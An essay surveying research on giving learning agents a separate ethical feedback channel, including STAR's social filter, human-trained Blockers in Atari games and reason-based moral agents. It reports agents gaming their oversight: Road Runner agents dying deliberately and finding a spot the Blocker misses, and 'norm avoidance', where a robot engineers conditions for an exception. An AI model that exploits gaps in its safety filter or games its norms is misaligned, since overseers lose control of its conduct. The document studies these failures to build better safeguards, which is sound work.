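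These large improvements don't show that people stopped mixing the two kinds of feedback. The guidance button gave Sophie new information, which would have helped even if people had kept using rewards as hints. A smaller test suggests that the information alone helped considerably. One of the researchers trained ten agents with guidance and ten without, giving exactly one reward after every action in both conditions. Her rewards followed the same rule each time, so guidance could not have made them clearer, yet it still cut the number of actions from 151.5 to 92.6. To find out whether the guidance button reduced the mixing, the researchers would have had to count how many rewards were still hints.

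People learn what a button is for by watching what it does. In the first experiment, many players tried object rewards early on and then abandoned them, telling interviewers that they "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the algorithm treated these rewards like any others. In a later online version, Sophie looked at each object it was considering before it acted. Players then gave 48% of their guidance when it had at least three equally good options, compared with 36% when Sophie didn't look around. The share they gave when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. Both shares include moments with exactly three options. An ethical channel is at a disadvantage because when the agent avoids an action someone objected to, that person sees nothing happen and may conclude that the button is broken.

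### Separate inputs, one model

An agent can mix two kinds of feedback in its records even when people give them through separate channels. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (2020) tested a robot with four kinds of human input on two tasks with 20 inexperienced users. Before each action, the robot announced its plan, and the user could reject it or name another action. Afterwards, the user could mark the action as good or bad or answer "I don't know". Users could also set rewards for intermediate goals before training began, and they could rearrange the objects by hand, for example to undo a mistake.

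The robot then combined advice and feedback in one function, $A(s,a)$, which predicts the action that the user would suggest or praise. The researchers justified this by assuming that both kinds of input guide the robot in the same way. This is reasonable for a task. But the café customer might reject a plan to cut in because it is rude, and later criticise waiting because it is slow. The combined function would store both objections as reasons to do something else, without recording that one was about rudeness and the other about speed.

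The same robot followed human input at first, then became more confident in what it had learned from the environment's reward. When its own estimate disagreed with a user's input, it could question the input and suggest another action. Human input sped up learning in both tasks, even though the researchers designed the second so that some of the input would be wrong. Some users did not accept the robot's questioning or suggestions, particularly when they didn't understand the reasons behind them.

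This safeguard would be harmful in an ethical channel. The robot detects a teacher's mistakes by comparing her input with task reward, but even a correct objection to the robot's conduct often conflicts with task reward. If the robot had learned that cutting in line gets the drink sooner, it would treat the customer's objection as a mistake and suggest cutting in line. It would need another way to spot mistakes, such as asking the customer again or asking someone else.

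### Which kinds of feedback people give well

Telling an agent what to do seems to suit people better than grading what it did. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, ten people without machine-learning knowledge judged a simulated agent's last action, and another ten recommended its next one. Those who recommended actions were more accurate, kept helping for longer and gave more advice per episode. They also thought the agent followed their advice better. A recommendation also contains more information, since picking one of eight actions conveys three bits and a right-or-wrong verdict conveys one. But the groups were small, and people can recommend a good action only if they know one.

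Recommendations also work poorly with two separate feedback channels. A customer who tells the robot to ask to go first has already weighed speed against manners, and she reports only the result. The robot can't tell whether she objected to the rudeness of cutting in or the slowness of waiting. Verdicts are less popular, but they keep the two standards separate if she gives one for each.

A person can give a verdict by pressing one of two buttons or by choosing a number. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared these formats in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each move as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the last hundred clips were the same as the first hundred.

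With two options, workers gave a clip the same rating both times in 76.3% of cases. With eleven, they did so in only 25.2%, but agreement rose to 58.2% when ratings one point apart were counted and to 77.7% when ratings two points apart were. Even with the two-point allowance, people choosing evenly at random would agree with themselves less often with eleven options (about 40% of the time) than with two (50%). The eleven-point scale also took hardly any more effort, with sessions averaging 29 minutes 56 seconds, compared with 29 minutes 22 seconds for two options. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two formats matched the quantities that TAMER, COACH and policy shaping try to learn. They also trained better models from numbers than from binary labels, after rescaling the numbers to account for each person's rating habits.

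Asking people to grade how unethical a move is, instead of answering yes or no, would therefore probably not exhaust them. Their inconsistency is more worrying. Only 76.3% of their verdicts stayed the same, even though the task was about as simple as robot tasks get and the question never changed. If workers marked moves as good for the task and later as bad conduct, some of those disagreements would be ordinary inconsistency.

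The timing of feedback also matters. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put people in virtual reality with a robot moving near them. The system asked one group for feedback, while the other group gave it whenever they chose. The researchers compared the feedback with a questionnaire about how safe people had felt and with a measure of how soon a collision would have occurred. Unprompted feedback better reflected how safe people felt. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to capturing objections to a robot's conduct, though a person can feel unsafe around a robot without thinking that it has done anything wrong. Only one of the 20 earlier studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed measured how safe people felt.

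Frequent prompts can make people less attentive. In earlier research on agents that ask many questions, some teachers reported that the questions made them "turn their brain off". But without prompts, a person's silence could mean either that she finds the robot's behaviour acceptable or that she hasn't noticed it. A designer could let people object at any time and occasionally ask about a randomly chosen moment when they had said nothing.

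Different forms of feedback can all express the same standard. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six forms in ten simulated environments. These included ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions, which attach a score to a whole group of similar states and actions. Descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations did better for a simulated swimming robot. A program, rather than people, computed all six forms from one underlying reward, so when two reward models disagreed, at least one was wrong. When a person gives task feedback and ethical feedback separately, they may intend the two to disagree. Descriptions look promising for this purpose because a person can use them to specify what they object to, as in "pushing past people is bad" rather than "bad robot". The study doesn't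 show whether real teachers could supply them reliably.

### Two buttons, two passes or two teachers

A designer who wants feedback on both the task and ethics can ask one person for both judgments at once, have that person review the same behaviour twice, or ask different people. Developers who collect separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for language models face the same choice.

A trainer who gives both kinds of feedback at once, using two buttons, only has to watch the agent once, and the agent can respond while she is still there. However, the agent may act faster than she can press both buttons. In the Mountain Car experiments described earlier, it acted about every 150 milliseconds. If she presses "effective" and then takes another 0.3 seconds to press "unacceptable", the agent will have acted twice more. An agent that assumes the same delay for both buttons will apply some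 of the feedback to the wrong action, so it needs a separate estimate of her reaction time for each. Because she makes both judgments at the same moment, one may also influence the other. For example, she may be reluctant to call a move effective if she has just judged it rude.

If a trainer judges recordings in two separate passes, one for the task and one for conduct, she is less rushed because she can stop and replay them. But two passes roughly double the work. At the pace of Yu and colleagues' workers, 200 clips would take almost an hour instead of half an hour. People's ratings can also change between passes. When those workers answered the same question about the same clips again, their ratings of the set changed significantly for 15 of the 45 who used two buttons and 27 of the 45 who used numbers. If everyone judged the task first, this drift would look like a difference between the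 two standards, so half the people should start with conduct. The agent must also wait for the recordings to be judged, and will go on misbehaving in the meantime.

With separate teachers, each person has one question to answer and half the labelling to do. But people use the same scale differently. In Yu and colleagues' study, a worker rating with two buttons differed significantly from 58.1% of the others in the group, and a worker rating with numbers differed from 84.4%. One task teacher and one ethics teacher would therefore disagree partly because they use the scale differently, and a designer would need several of each to average this out. The task's outcome may also influence a separate ethics teacher's judgments. If she sees the robot return with the drink, she may excuse how it got there. Cutting the clip before the end would prevent this but also hide consequences that she may have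 good reason to consider.

I expect two passes to suit recorded behaviour and two buttons to suit slow robots, but no one has compared these arrangements for task and ethical feedback.

### A test for mixing

Such a comparison needs behaviour in which success and acceptability vary independently. Suppose viewers see four clips of the café robot. In two, it pushes past people to reach the counter, and in the other two it takes the same route at the same speed around delivery crates. In one clip of each pair it gets the drink, and in the other the drink has sold out. The sell-out makes the errand fail without changing how the robot treated anyone. The viewers' task marks should therefore depend on whether the robot got the drink, and their conduct marks on whether people were in the way.

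The percentages below are invented and show how many viewers press "unacceptable".

| | Gets the drink | Drink sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes past people | 70% | 90% |
| Goes round crates | 5% | 25% |

Replacing crates with people raises the figure by 65 points in either column, so the channel picks up objections to conduct. The sell-out raises it by 20 points in either row, which is the leak from task to ethics. An agent trained on these answers would learn that coming back empty-handed is slightly immoral. The change in task marks when people replace the crates measures the leak from ethics to task. A group with a single good-or-bad button would provide a baseline.

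How the robot fails matters. If it fails because it cut in where that saved no time, viewers might reasonably object more to the pointless rudeness, and the gap would reflect their ethics instead of a mix-up. Every viewer should also judge some clips twice on the same question, so that the researchers can tell leakage from inconsistency. The robot's earlier behaviour must be the same for everyone, because the virtual-dog experiment showed that people judge a move partly by what came before it.

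To compare the three arrangements fairly, the experimenters would record the time per clip, the delay before each press and the viewers' ratings of their workload. They would also need a live session with a learning robot, because its responses may change how people use the buttons. Sophie's players stopped giving object rewards when these had no visible effect, and people who see a robot respond only to the task button may start using it for their moral objections too. The experimenters could check for this by staging the same rude act early and late in the session and recording which button people press each time.

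## How does a separate channel for unacceptable actions work?

Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018) give the fullest account of the moral channel in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, but they call the method STAR ("Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement") and write about social norms instead of morality. As in M-TAMER, a human teammate judges effectiveness and conduct on separate channels. A short conference version by Alkoby and colleagues (2019) describes the same framework without the experiments.

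### Two functions and a filter

STAR keeps M-TAMER's two functions and assumes that the person giving feedback has both in mind. The effectiveness function, $H_e: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$, scores an action in a state, and the social function, $H_s: S \times A \to \{0,1\}$, returns 1 for a permissible action and 0 for any other. The agent learns an estimate of each, $\hat H_e$ and $\hat H_s$, and repeats the following loop:

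1. The agent proposes the action with the highest predicted effectiveness.
2. A social filter checks the proposal against $\hat H_s$. If the prediction is 0, the agent drops that action and proposes the next most effective one, until a proposal passes.
3. The agent performs the action that passed.
4. The person judges the action on both channels.
5. A supervised learner adjusts the two models to fit these judgments.

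The resulting policy is

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,\hat H_s(s,a)=1} \hat H_e(s,a)$$

As in TAMER, neither model passes value back from later states, because the researchers assume a person's judgment already accounts for an action's long-term effects. This assumption is harder to defend when ethical harm is delayed.

Suppose the café robot's filter has no labels yet and passes everything. The robot proposes cutting in, which it expects to score 9, and does so. The customer presses "effective" and "unacceptable". The expected score stays at 9, but the filter's prediction that cutting in is permissible moves towards 0. After enough of these presses, the filter rejects cutting in. The robot then proposes asking to go first, which scores 6 and passes, so it never considers waiting. Because the expected score for cutting in hasn't changed, the robot can still take the quick route when crates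 stand in place of the queue, provided the filter has learned to tell crates from people.

### Why norms get a function of their own

Alkoby and colleagues object that most approaches use the same formalism for the goal and for the social limits on pursuing it. They grant that this can make the calculations easier, but they regard goals and norms as independent objectives and want to be able to represent them differently. They also distinguish their norms from the limits in most research on safe reinforcement learning, where an action counts as unsafe only if it leads to an undesired state. Stealing a million dollars, for example, is unacceptable even though having the money is a desirable state.

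This argument supports having two functions, but it doesn't show that one should be a number and the other a yes or no. The researchers chose the binary form for a more practical reason, which was to avoid optimizing several objectives at once. As a result, the robot would still ask even if cutting in were worth 900 instead of 9, because an action's effectiveness doesn't affect whether it passes the filter.

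A separate filter can also work with agents other than the one it was built for. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained such a filter on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched an agent play and blocked any "catastrophic" action before it happened. A neural network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then took over. In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the ordinary game. The Blocker stopped every violation by several other agents, including one that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and they all still mastered the game. The learned norm was about as simple as a norm can be, but it was plainly distinct from any one agent's task policy.

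The same experiments give a reason to leave the filter on. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but never blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty exceeded anything they could gain in an episode. To find out why in Pong, the researchers counted how often the filtered agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone. It tried about once in a hundred episodes while it was learning, and stopped trying when they froze its learning and had it always take its top-ranked action. They concluded that as the agent kept learning, it forgot how bad the zone was and had to try entering it again to relearn this.

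### Multiagent Tetris

To test STAR, Alkoby and colleagues needed a task in which an effective action could be impermissible. They compare it to a crew building a house, whose members share a goal but want different floor plans. In their game, Multiagent Tetris, agents take turns placing blocks on one board, and the whole team scores when any of them clears a row. The blocks' colours don't affect whether a row clears, but each agent likes or dislikes seeing certain colours side by side.

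An agent's *affinity* for a board is the number of neighbouring pairs it likes minus the number it dislikes, with strong preferences counted twice. If an agent likes red next to blue and strongly dislikes blue next to green, its affinity for a board with 6 red-blue pairs and 8 blue-green pairs is 6 − 16 = −10. The experiments used two agents and three colours, and both agents were indifferent to pairs of the same colour. The last column is the sum of the two agents' values.

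| Neighbouring colours | First agent | Second agent | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Red and blue | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Red and green | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The researchers gave the team one of two social codes. Under the *global* code, a move is unacceptable if it lowers the sum of the agents' affinities, so one agent may lose if the others gain at least as much. Under the *simple* code, a move is unacceptable if it harms any other agent.

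The simple and global codes each forbid some moves that the other permits. The global code lets either agent add a single red-blue pair, while the simple code lets only the first agent do so, because that agent harms only itself. The global code forbids both agents to add a single red-green pair, but the simple code permits the second agent to add one. An agent's social model therefore has to take account of whose turn it is under the simple code but not under the global one.

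### What the agents learned

Alkoby and colleagues compared four ways of giving agents feedback. In the *parallel* design, which is STAR itself, agents received feedback through both channels. In two other designs, they received it through only the effectiveness channel or only the social one. The *blended* design sent all feedback through the effectiveness channel, positive if an action was effective or permissible and negative if it was ineffective or unacceptable.

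During these runs, a program gave the feedback in place of a person pressing buttons. It followed a fixed policy that a person had taught it. Each design played the same ten games with the blocks in the same order. The researchers also calculated the most rows that a team could clear using only permissible moves. They plotted the results as curves and compared the designs by rank.

| Feedback design | Share of permissible actions | Rows cleared |
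|---|---|---|
| Social only | Highest | Fewest |
| Effectiveness only | Low | Most |
| Blended | Low, mostly similar to effectiveness only | Fairly close to effectiveness only |
| Parallel (STAR) | Improved over the games | Close to the permissible maximum in the last three games |

In this game, two clean signals taught the agents both functions within ten games. The permissible maximum was low, though. Under the simple code, the teams with effectiveness-only and blended feedback cleared so many more rows that the researchers left them off the graph. STAR lost little by learning the norm imperfectly, but obeying the norm meant clearing far fewer rows.

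The poor results of blended feedback are weaker evidence for separate channels than they seem. Under the stated rule, an effective but unacceptable action qualifies for both positive and negative feedback, and so does an ineffective but permissible one. An agent cannot learn from that signal to prefer the permissible action. Alkoby and colleagues did not test a fairer version of blended feedback that is negative whenever the action is unacceptable, which is closer to how an annoyed teammate would use a single button.

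The feedback program also avoided mistakes that people might make, such as pressing the wrong button or judging a rude move less harshly because it cleared a row. The experiment therefore shows what an agent can do with two well-separated signals, but not whether people would provide them.

### Testing the assumptions

Alkoby and colleagues assume that an agent that has properly learned the team's social function will always act permissibly, so any impermissible act must come from faulty learning. This assumption depends on four others about norms and teams.

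They assume that every action is clearly permissible or clearly not, and have in mind matters on which people broadly agree, such as driving norms in a particular city. Even driving norms have exceptions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A yes-or-no function can represent this exception because its output depends on the state as well as the action. But the agent would need labelled examples of safe and unsafe turns, and its description of the state would have to include whatever makes a turn safe. Neufeld avoids the labels by writing the norms in a formal logic that allows exceptions and using a theorem prover to check whether they forbid an action.

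A binary function has no degrees of acceptability, which also affects what the robot does. Once the customer marks asking to go first as permissible, the robot will ask at every queue, because asking is faster than waiting.

The assumption that every state offers a permissible action can fail in Multiagent Tetris. Suppose that every exposed block is green and the first agent has to place a red one. If no placement clears a row, each one adds at least one red-green pair and nothing to offset it, so both codes forbid them all. STAR's loop has no rule for this case. Other systems do, and their rules lead to different moves. Suppose the red block is a straight bar of four squares and the surface is flat. Placed upright, the bar touches one green square and lowers the second agent's affinity by 2 points, while laid flat it touches four and lowers it by 8.

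- Neufeld describes a supervisor that filters out forbidden actions. If nothing is left, it scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and recommends the lesser evil. If each disliked pair counted as a violation, it would stand the bar upright.
- In one of their games, Saunders and colleagues never blocked the action with the lowest score from the Blocker. That score reflects how sure the network is that an action is forbidden, which is not the same as how bad the action is, so the bar could end up either way.
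- Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, subtract 10 from the estimated value of any action their filter flags. When it flags everything, all the actions lose the same amount, and the agent takes the most effective one. It would lay the bar flat if that helped more with clearing rows.

STAR also requires the team to agree on its norms. The experiments guaranteed this by using a single source of feedback and telling it which code to follow. If one teammate followed the global code and another the simple one, they would give the second agent opposite labels for the same red-blue pair. A single $\hat H_s$ can match the labels of one of them, or of whoever presses the button more often, but it can't represent the disagreement.

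Finally, Alkoby and colleagues exclude unacceptable actions that could cause real harm, which they think should be forbidden outright, for example by law. STAR needs this restriction because a person can object only to what the agent has already done, so an untrained filter has to let an offence through before it can learn to stop the next one. That is tolerable if the offence is jumping a queue, but not if it is running someone over. Saunders and colleagues dealt with this problem by having the overseer block actions beforehand, which works only if the environment is slow enough for a person to step in.

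### What a wrong filter entry costs

A filter can permit an action that people object to or forbid one that they would accept. In the café, these two mistakes have different results.

| Filter's mistake | What the robot does | Effectiveness | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Asks to go first | 6 | 0.5 |
| Permits cutting in | Cuts in | 9 | 2 |
| Forbids asking | Waits | 4 | 0 |
| Forbids waiting | Asks, and has no option left if refused | 6 | 0.5 |

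When the filter wrongly permits cutting in, people can see the offence and press the button to correct the mistake. But STAR's loop also makes such mistakes more likely to affect what the agent does, because the agent checks actions from most to least effective and performs the first one that passes. Suppose a state offers ten unacceptable shortcuts, all more effective than the best permissible action, and the filter catches each with a probability of 95%. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

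A learning agent can also find these gaps and return to them. In Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote, and Saunders and colleagues counted dying on the first level as a catastrophe. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat that level, where points come easily, so agents learn to die on purpose. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, which the Blocker failed to recognize. Deaths then rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

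The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A few mistaken presses on an ethical channel can do a lot of damage, and checking existing labels may help more than adding many new ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much a filter's mistakes matter by comparing a learned filter with a perfect one. Their agents played 25 text adventure games in which annotators had marked the immoral actions and graded them from 1 to 3. The learned filter was a language model trained on everyday moral judgments, and the perfect one used the annotations. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the grades of its immoral actions in an episode.

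| Filter | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The learned filter reduced violations only about 40% as much as the perfect one did. The violations that remained under the perfect filter came from situations the agent could not avoid, which is further evidence that a permissible action is not always available. Neither filter reduced progress much, in contrast to Multiagent Tetris, but these agents made little progress in the games even without a filter. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral, so a more capable agent might lose more progress by avoiding such actions.

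When the filter wrongly forbids asking, the robot loses 2 points of effectiveness on each errand. The customer sees the robot waiting politely and has no offence to report. STAR sends the learner only actions the robot has performed, so the customer can't say that asking would have been fine. The filter's entry for asking can change only if the model generalizes from labels on similar actions.

Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study learners in this position, like a shopper who can find out whether an apple is good only by eating it. They prove that the number of mistakes over $n$ decisions stays constant, grows at most logarithmically, grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, or grows in proportion to $n$, depending on how varied the possible rules are. Their learner may choose which apple to judge next, but a robot must take queues as they come. For that setting,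 they cite earlier work in which the logarithmic case disappears.

An invented example shows where the square root comes from. A robot runs 10,000 errands, 100 in each of 100 kinds of situation. It believes a shortcut is unacceptable in all of them, but it might be wrong about one. Trying the shortcut once in each kind could cause 100 offences, while never trying it could mean missing 100 harmless chances in the one kind where people wouldn't have minded.

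The usual remedy is to check some rejected cases at random. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies it to a classifier that decides when to consult an expert, and which would otherwise get no feedback when it wrongly decided not to. A café robot that did this would occasionally try an action it had classified as forbidden, which is acceptable for asking a favour but not for shoving someone. It could instead describe the action and ask whether people would mind. Saunders and colleagues suggest something similar for unfamiliar situations, where the system would block the action and have a person judge it later.

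Raising the filter's threshold makes it block fewer harmless actions, but it can also let more catastrophic ones through. Saunders and colleagues wanted no catastrophes, so they suggest starting with a threshold that blocks many harmless actions and raising it until the agent can learn its task. With this approach, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders committed no catastrophes and still played well.

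Getting both kinds of mistake down takes more labels, and violations become harder to collect as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per judgment, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the filter needs as examples. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had it been that high from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

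*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) presents a later method that requires fewer human judgments. It collects feedback on whole stretches of behaviour between rounds of training, picks which stretches to show, and learns a cost function instead of a yes-or-no filter. Because each judgment covers a whole stretch, the system has to work out which moment the person objected to.

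## What other forms can an ethical signal take?

A customer who marks cutting in as unacceptable doesn't tell the robot why, or what it should have done. She could give it a reason. The robot could also learn from how people ordinarily behave, from demonstrations of the errand, or from her answers to questions it chooses. Researchers have built agents that learn from each of these signals.

### Reasons

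Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that rewards are poor substitutes for reasons. Suppose someone must choose between keeping a dinner promise and saving a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise is still a reason against it, which explains why she owes her friend an apology. A single reward for each action leaves out the outweighed reason. An agent trained on such rewards can justify its choice only by pointing out that it maximized them.

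*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Dargasz (2025), describes an agent that learns directly from reasons. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. If it collides with someone on the bridge, it may knock them into the river. Other people fall in from the shore and drown unless the agent pulls them out.

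When the agent violates a duty, a *moral judge* names the duty and the fact that makes it apply, such as "rescue, because someone is in the water". The agent stores this as a *default rule*, which applies unless a higher-ranked rule overrides it. If the duty is to avoid something, such as pushing people, the agent filters out the forbidden actions and continues its delivery. If the duty is to achieve something, such as a rescue, a separately trained policy takes over until the agent has done it. STAR could produce a rescue only by learning to reject every step that doesn't lead toward it.

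The agent starts without any rules, and its learning might go as follows:

1. It carries on with a delivery while someone is drowning. The judge returns "rescue, because someone is in the water", and the agent adds this rule.
2. It knocks someone off the bridge and learns a second rule in the same way: "don't push, because someone is on the bridge".
3. It reaches the bridge when someone is on it and someone else is in the water. The quickest way to the drowning person is down, through the person on the bridge. No action satisfies both duties and neither rule outranks the other, so the agent picks one at random. It picks "don't push" and steps left.
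4. The judge again returns "rescue, because someone is in the water". The agent already has this rule, so it only ranks it above the one it followed.
5. In the next conflict of this kind, it reverses its earlier choice and moves down.

This procedure adds rankings but never deletes them. If the judge later decided that not pushing mattered more, each rule would outrank the other. By the definitions in the thesis, each would then defeat the other, and the agent would recognize neither duty.

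After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the judge's ranking. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered every package. Someone fell into the water in 631 episodes, and the agent rescued them each time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always when it had detected a conflict.

An agent that maximized a weighted sum of task and moral rewards completed all its deliveries and rescues without pushing anyone. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. The reason-based agent treats any delay as a breach of its duty to rescue, so it faced a conflict that waiting one step would have resolved.

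Its ranking also doesn't account for probabilities. Dargasz ran 1,000 trials that began with the conflict. Each collision had a 50% chance of knocking the person into the water, and anyone in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step. The agent pushed someone 450 times and completed only 413 rescues.

The rules carried over to new layouts better than the agent's ability to follow them. When people began falling in from the bridge instead of the shore, the rescue policy kept heading for the old spot. Retraining that one policy solved the problem, whereas the rival method needed a new weight and complete retraining. In another test, the person blocking the left bridge was moved to the right one. The network that predicts collisions had learned the old layout, so it failed to identify which actions would push people. The agent still had the rule against pushing, but it pushed people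 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict.

The judge in these experiments was a program with fixed rules. Dargasz argues, plausibly, that people offer reasons naturally, but the environment gave the agent a label for every morally relevant fact, and a person might cite a fact the agent has no label for. Someone also has to supply the exceptions. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, or bring it back into force, can be harder than writing the norm, and proposes an algorithm to extract them automatically. He also warns of *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games its norms. For example, a robot that may skip the queue when its ice cream is melting could delay until the ice cream melts so that it can skip the queue.

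### Ordinary conduct

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) want to spare designers from listing ethical rules. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever their goals. The designer writes a reward for the task alone and collects records of people pursuing other goals, or none in particular. For a supermarket robot, these could be records of people walking around a shopping district.

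The method compares the probability $p_A(a|s)$ that the agent takes an action with the probability $p_P(a|s)$ that people do. It then adds the following adjustment to the task reward:

$$F(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D(s) & \text{if } p_A(a|s)>p_P(a|s) \text{ and } p_P(a|s)<\tau_n\\ +c_p D(s) & \text{if } p_A(a|s)<p_P(a|s) \text{ and } p_P(a|s)>\tau_p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $D(s)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the agent's probabilities in that state differ from people's. The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to zero and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent loses points for actions people almost never take and gains points for actions they nearly always take. The constants $c_n$ and $c_p$ set the size of the penalty and the bonus.

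Wu and Lin estimate people's probabilities with the formula from Griffith and colleagues' Advise. They count each recorded choice as a "right" label and shift the counts in each state so they average zero. In their experiments, they set the reliability $C$ to 0.95.

Suppose ten customers reach the café counter. Six wait, four ask to go first, and nobody cuts in. The formula turns these counts into a probability of 99.7% for waiting, 0.3% for asking and almost zero for cutting in. If the robot cuts in 70% of the time, asks 20% and waits 10%, the divergence is about 12.7. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.8 and both constants at 1, the robot gains 12.7 points for waiting and loses 12.7 for cutting in. It also loses 12.7 for asking, although four of the ten customers asked.

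The method therefore requires both that most behaviour is ethical and that whatever the majority doesn't do is usually wrong. A robot may need to enter the kitchen for its job, while customers hardly ever do because they have no reason to. If the records cover that doorway, the robot loses points for going in. And where most drivers speed, a self-driving car would earn a bonus for speeding. Wu and Lin ask for records of people with diverse goals to reduce such biases. This would help with the kitchen if some of those people worked there, but not with the speeding.

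They tested the method in three simulated scenarios.

| Scenario | Task reward | What the simulated people do | Effect of ethics shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | +20 for the milk, −1 for other moves | Avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones, each with 95% probability | Agent steps on fewer quiet babies and comforts more crying ones |
| Driving and Avoiding | −20 for a collision, +0.5 for driving straight | Avoid injured cats first, then other cars | Agent hits far fewer cats, with no significant change in collisions |
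| Driving and Rescuing | Similar to Driving and Avoiding | Pick up elderly people with dementia stranded in traffic | Agent rescues many more people and earns slightly less reward |

The milk scenario takes place on a 10-by-10 grid with 16 babies, five of them crying. The agent can take any of 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, each 18 steps long, so it has many ways to be considerate without losing time. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it could plan a route past several of them. Wu and Lin present their results as curves, averaged over 150 or 1,000 runs.

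The researchers generated all of the "human" data from random movement plus ethical rules that they wrote themselves. The experiments show that an agent can pick up rules from behaviour that follows them while doing its task almost as well, but they don't test whether most human behaviour is ethical. Real people also have habits that are neither right nor wrong, such as keeping to one side of a corridor, and this method would reward those habits too.

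### Demonstrations that follow an unstated rule

Wu and Lin's agent learns a single policy, so an observer can't tell whether it took an action for the task or for ethical reasons. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues raise this objection and train two policies instead. One maximizes the game's reward, and the other imitates demonstrators who obey a rule the agent isn't given.

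The test is Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for winning. Losing deducts 500 points, and each step deducts 1. The player can eat ghosts only for a short time after swallowing a special capsule. In the demonstrations, the player avoids eating ghosts.

The researchers used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It recovered weights from 100 demonstrations of about +0.003 for a dot, +0.055 for winning, −0.971 for eating a ghost and −0.234 for losing. They then trained the constrained policy on this reward function.

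At each step, a learned selector decides which policy controls Pac-Man. The selector is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns which of several options works best in a given situation. Its only input is the distance to the nearest edible ghost. After each move, it receives a weighted sum of two scores, one for how good the move was for the game and one for how good it was under the recovered reward. Both scores include the expected value of the next state.

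Over 100 games, the reward-seeking policy averaged 1,675.86 points. The constrained policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. With a moderate weight on the constraint, the selector learned to use the constrained policy whenever a ghost was edible, which is the only time the rule can be broken, and the reward-seeking policy otherwise. The agent ate many ghosts at a weight of 0.215 but almost none above 0.22.

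The selector makes it easy to see which policy is acting, though not why that policy chose a particular move. It also had little room to improve the score in this game, because a player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370 points, about 100 more than the constrained policy averaged.

Noothigattu and colleagues also made the rule easy to find. They generated the demonstrations with a program that lost 1,000 points for eating a ghost and moved at random 3% of the time. The number of ghosts eaten was one of only four features the algorithm could use to explain the behaviour, and without it the algorithm could not have represented the rule.

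More importantly, the recovered reward mixes ethics with the task. It favours eating dots and winning and penalizes losing, because the demonstrators did the whole task while obeying the rule. The constrained policy is therefore a second way of playing the game rather than a separate judgment of conduct. Similarly, a customer who showed the café robot how to do an errand politely would also show it her route, pace and choice of table.

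### Choosing what to ask and how

A robot can ask people directly about its conduct, but they have limited time to answer. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose which situations to ask about and in which format, so that it can learn to avoid *negative side effects*. These are immediate, unwanted results of its actions that its task model leaves out, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal.

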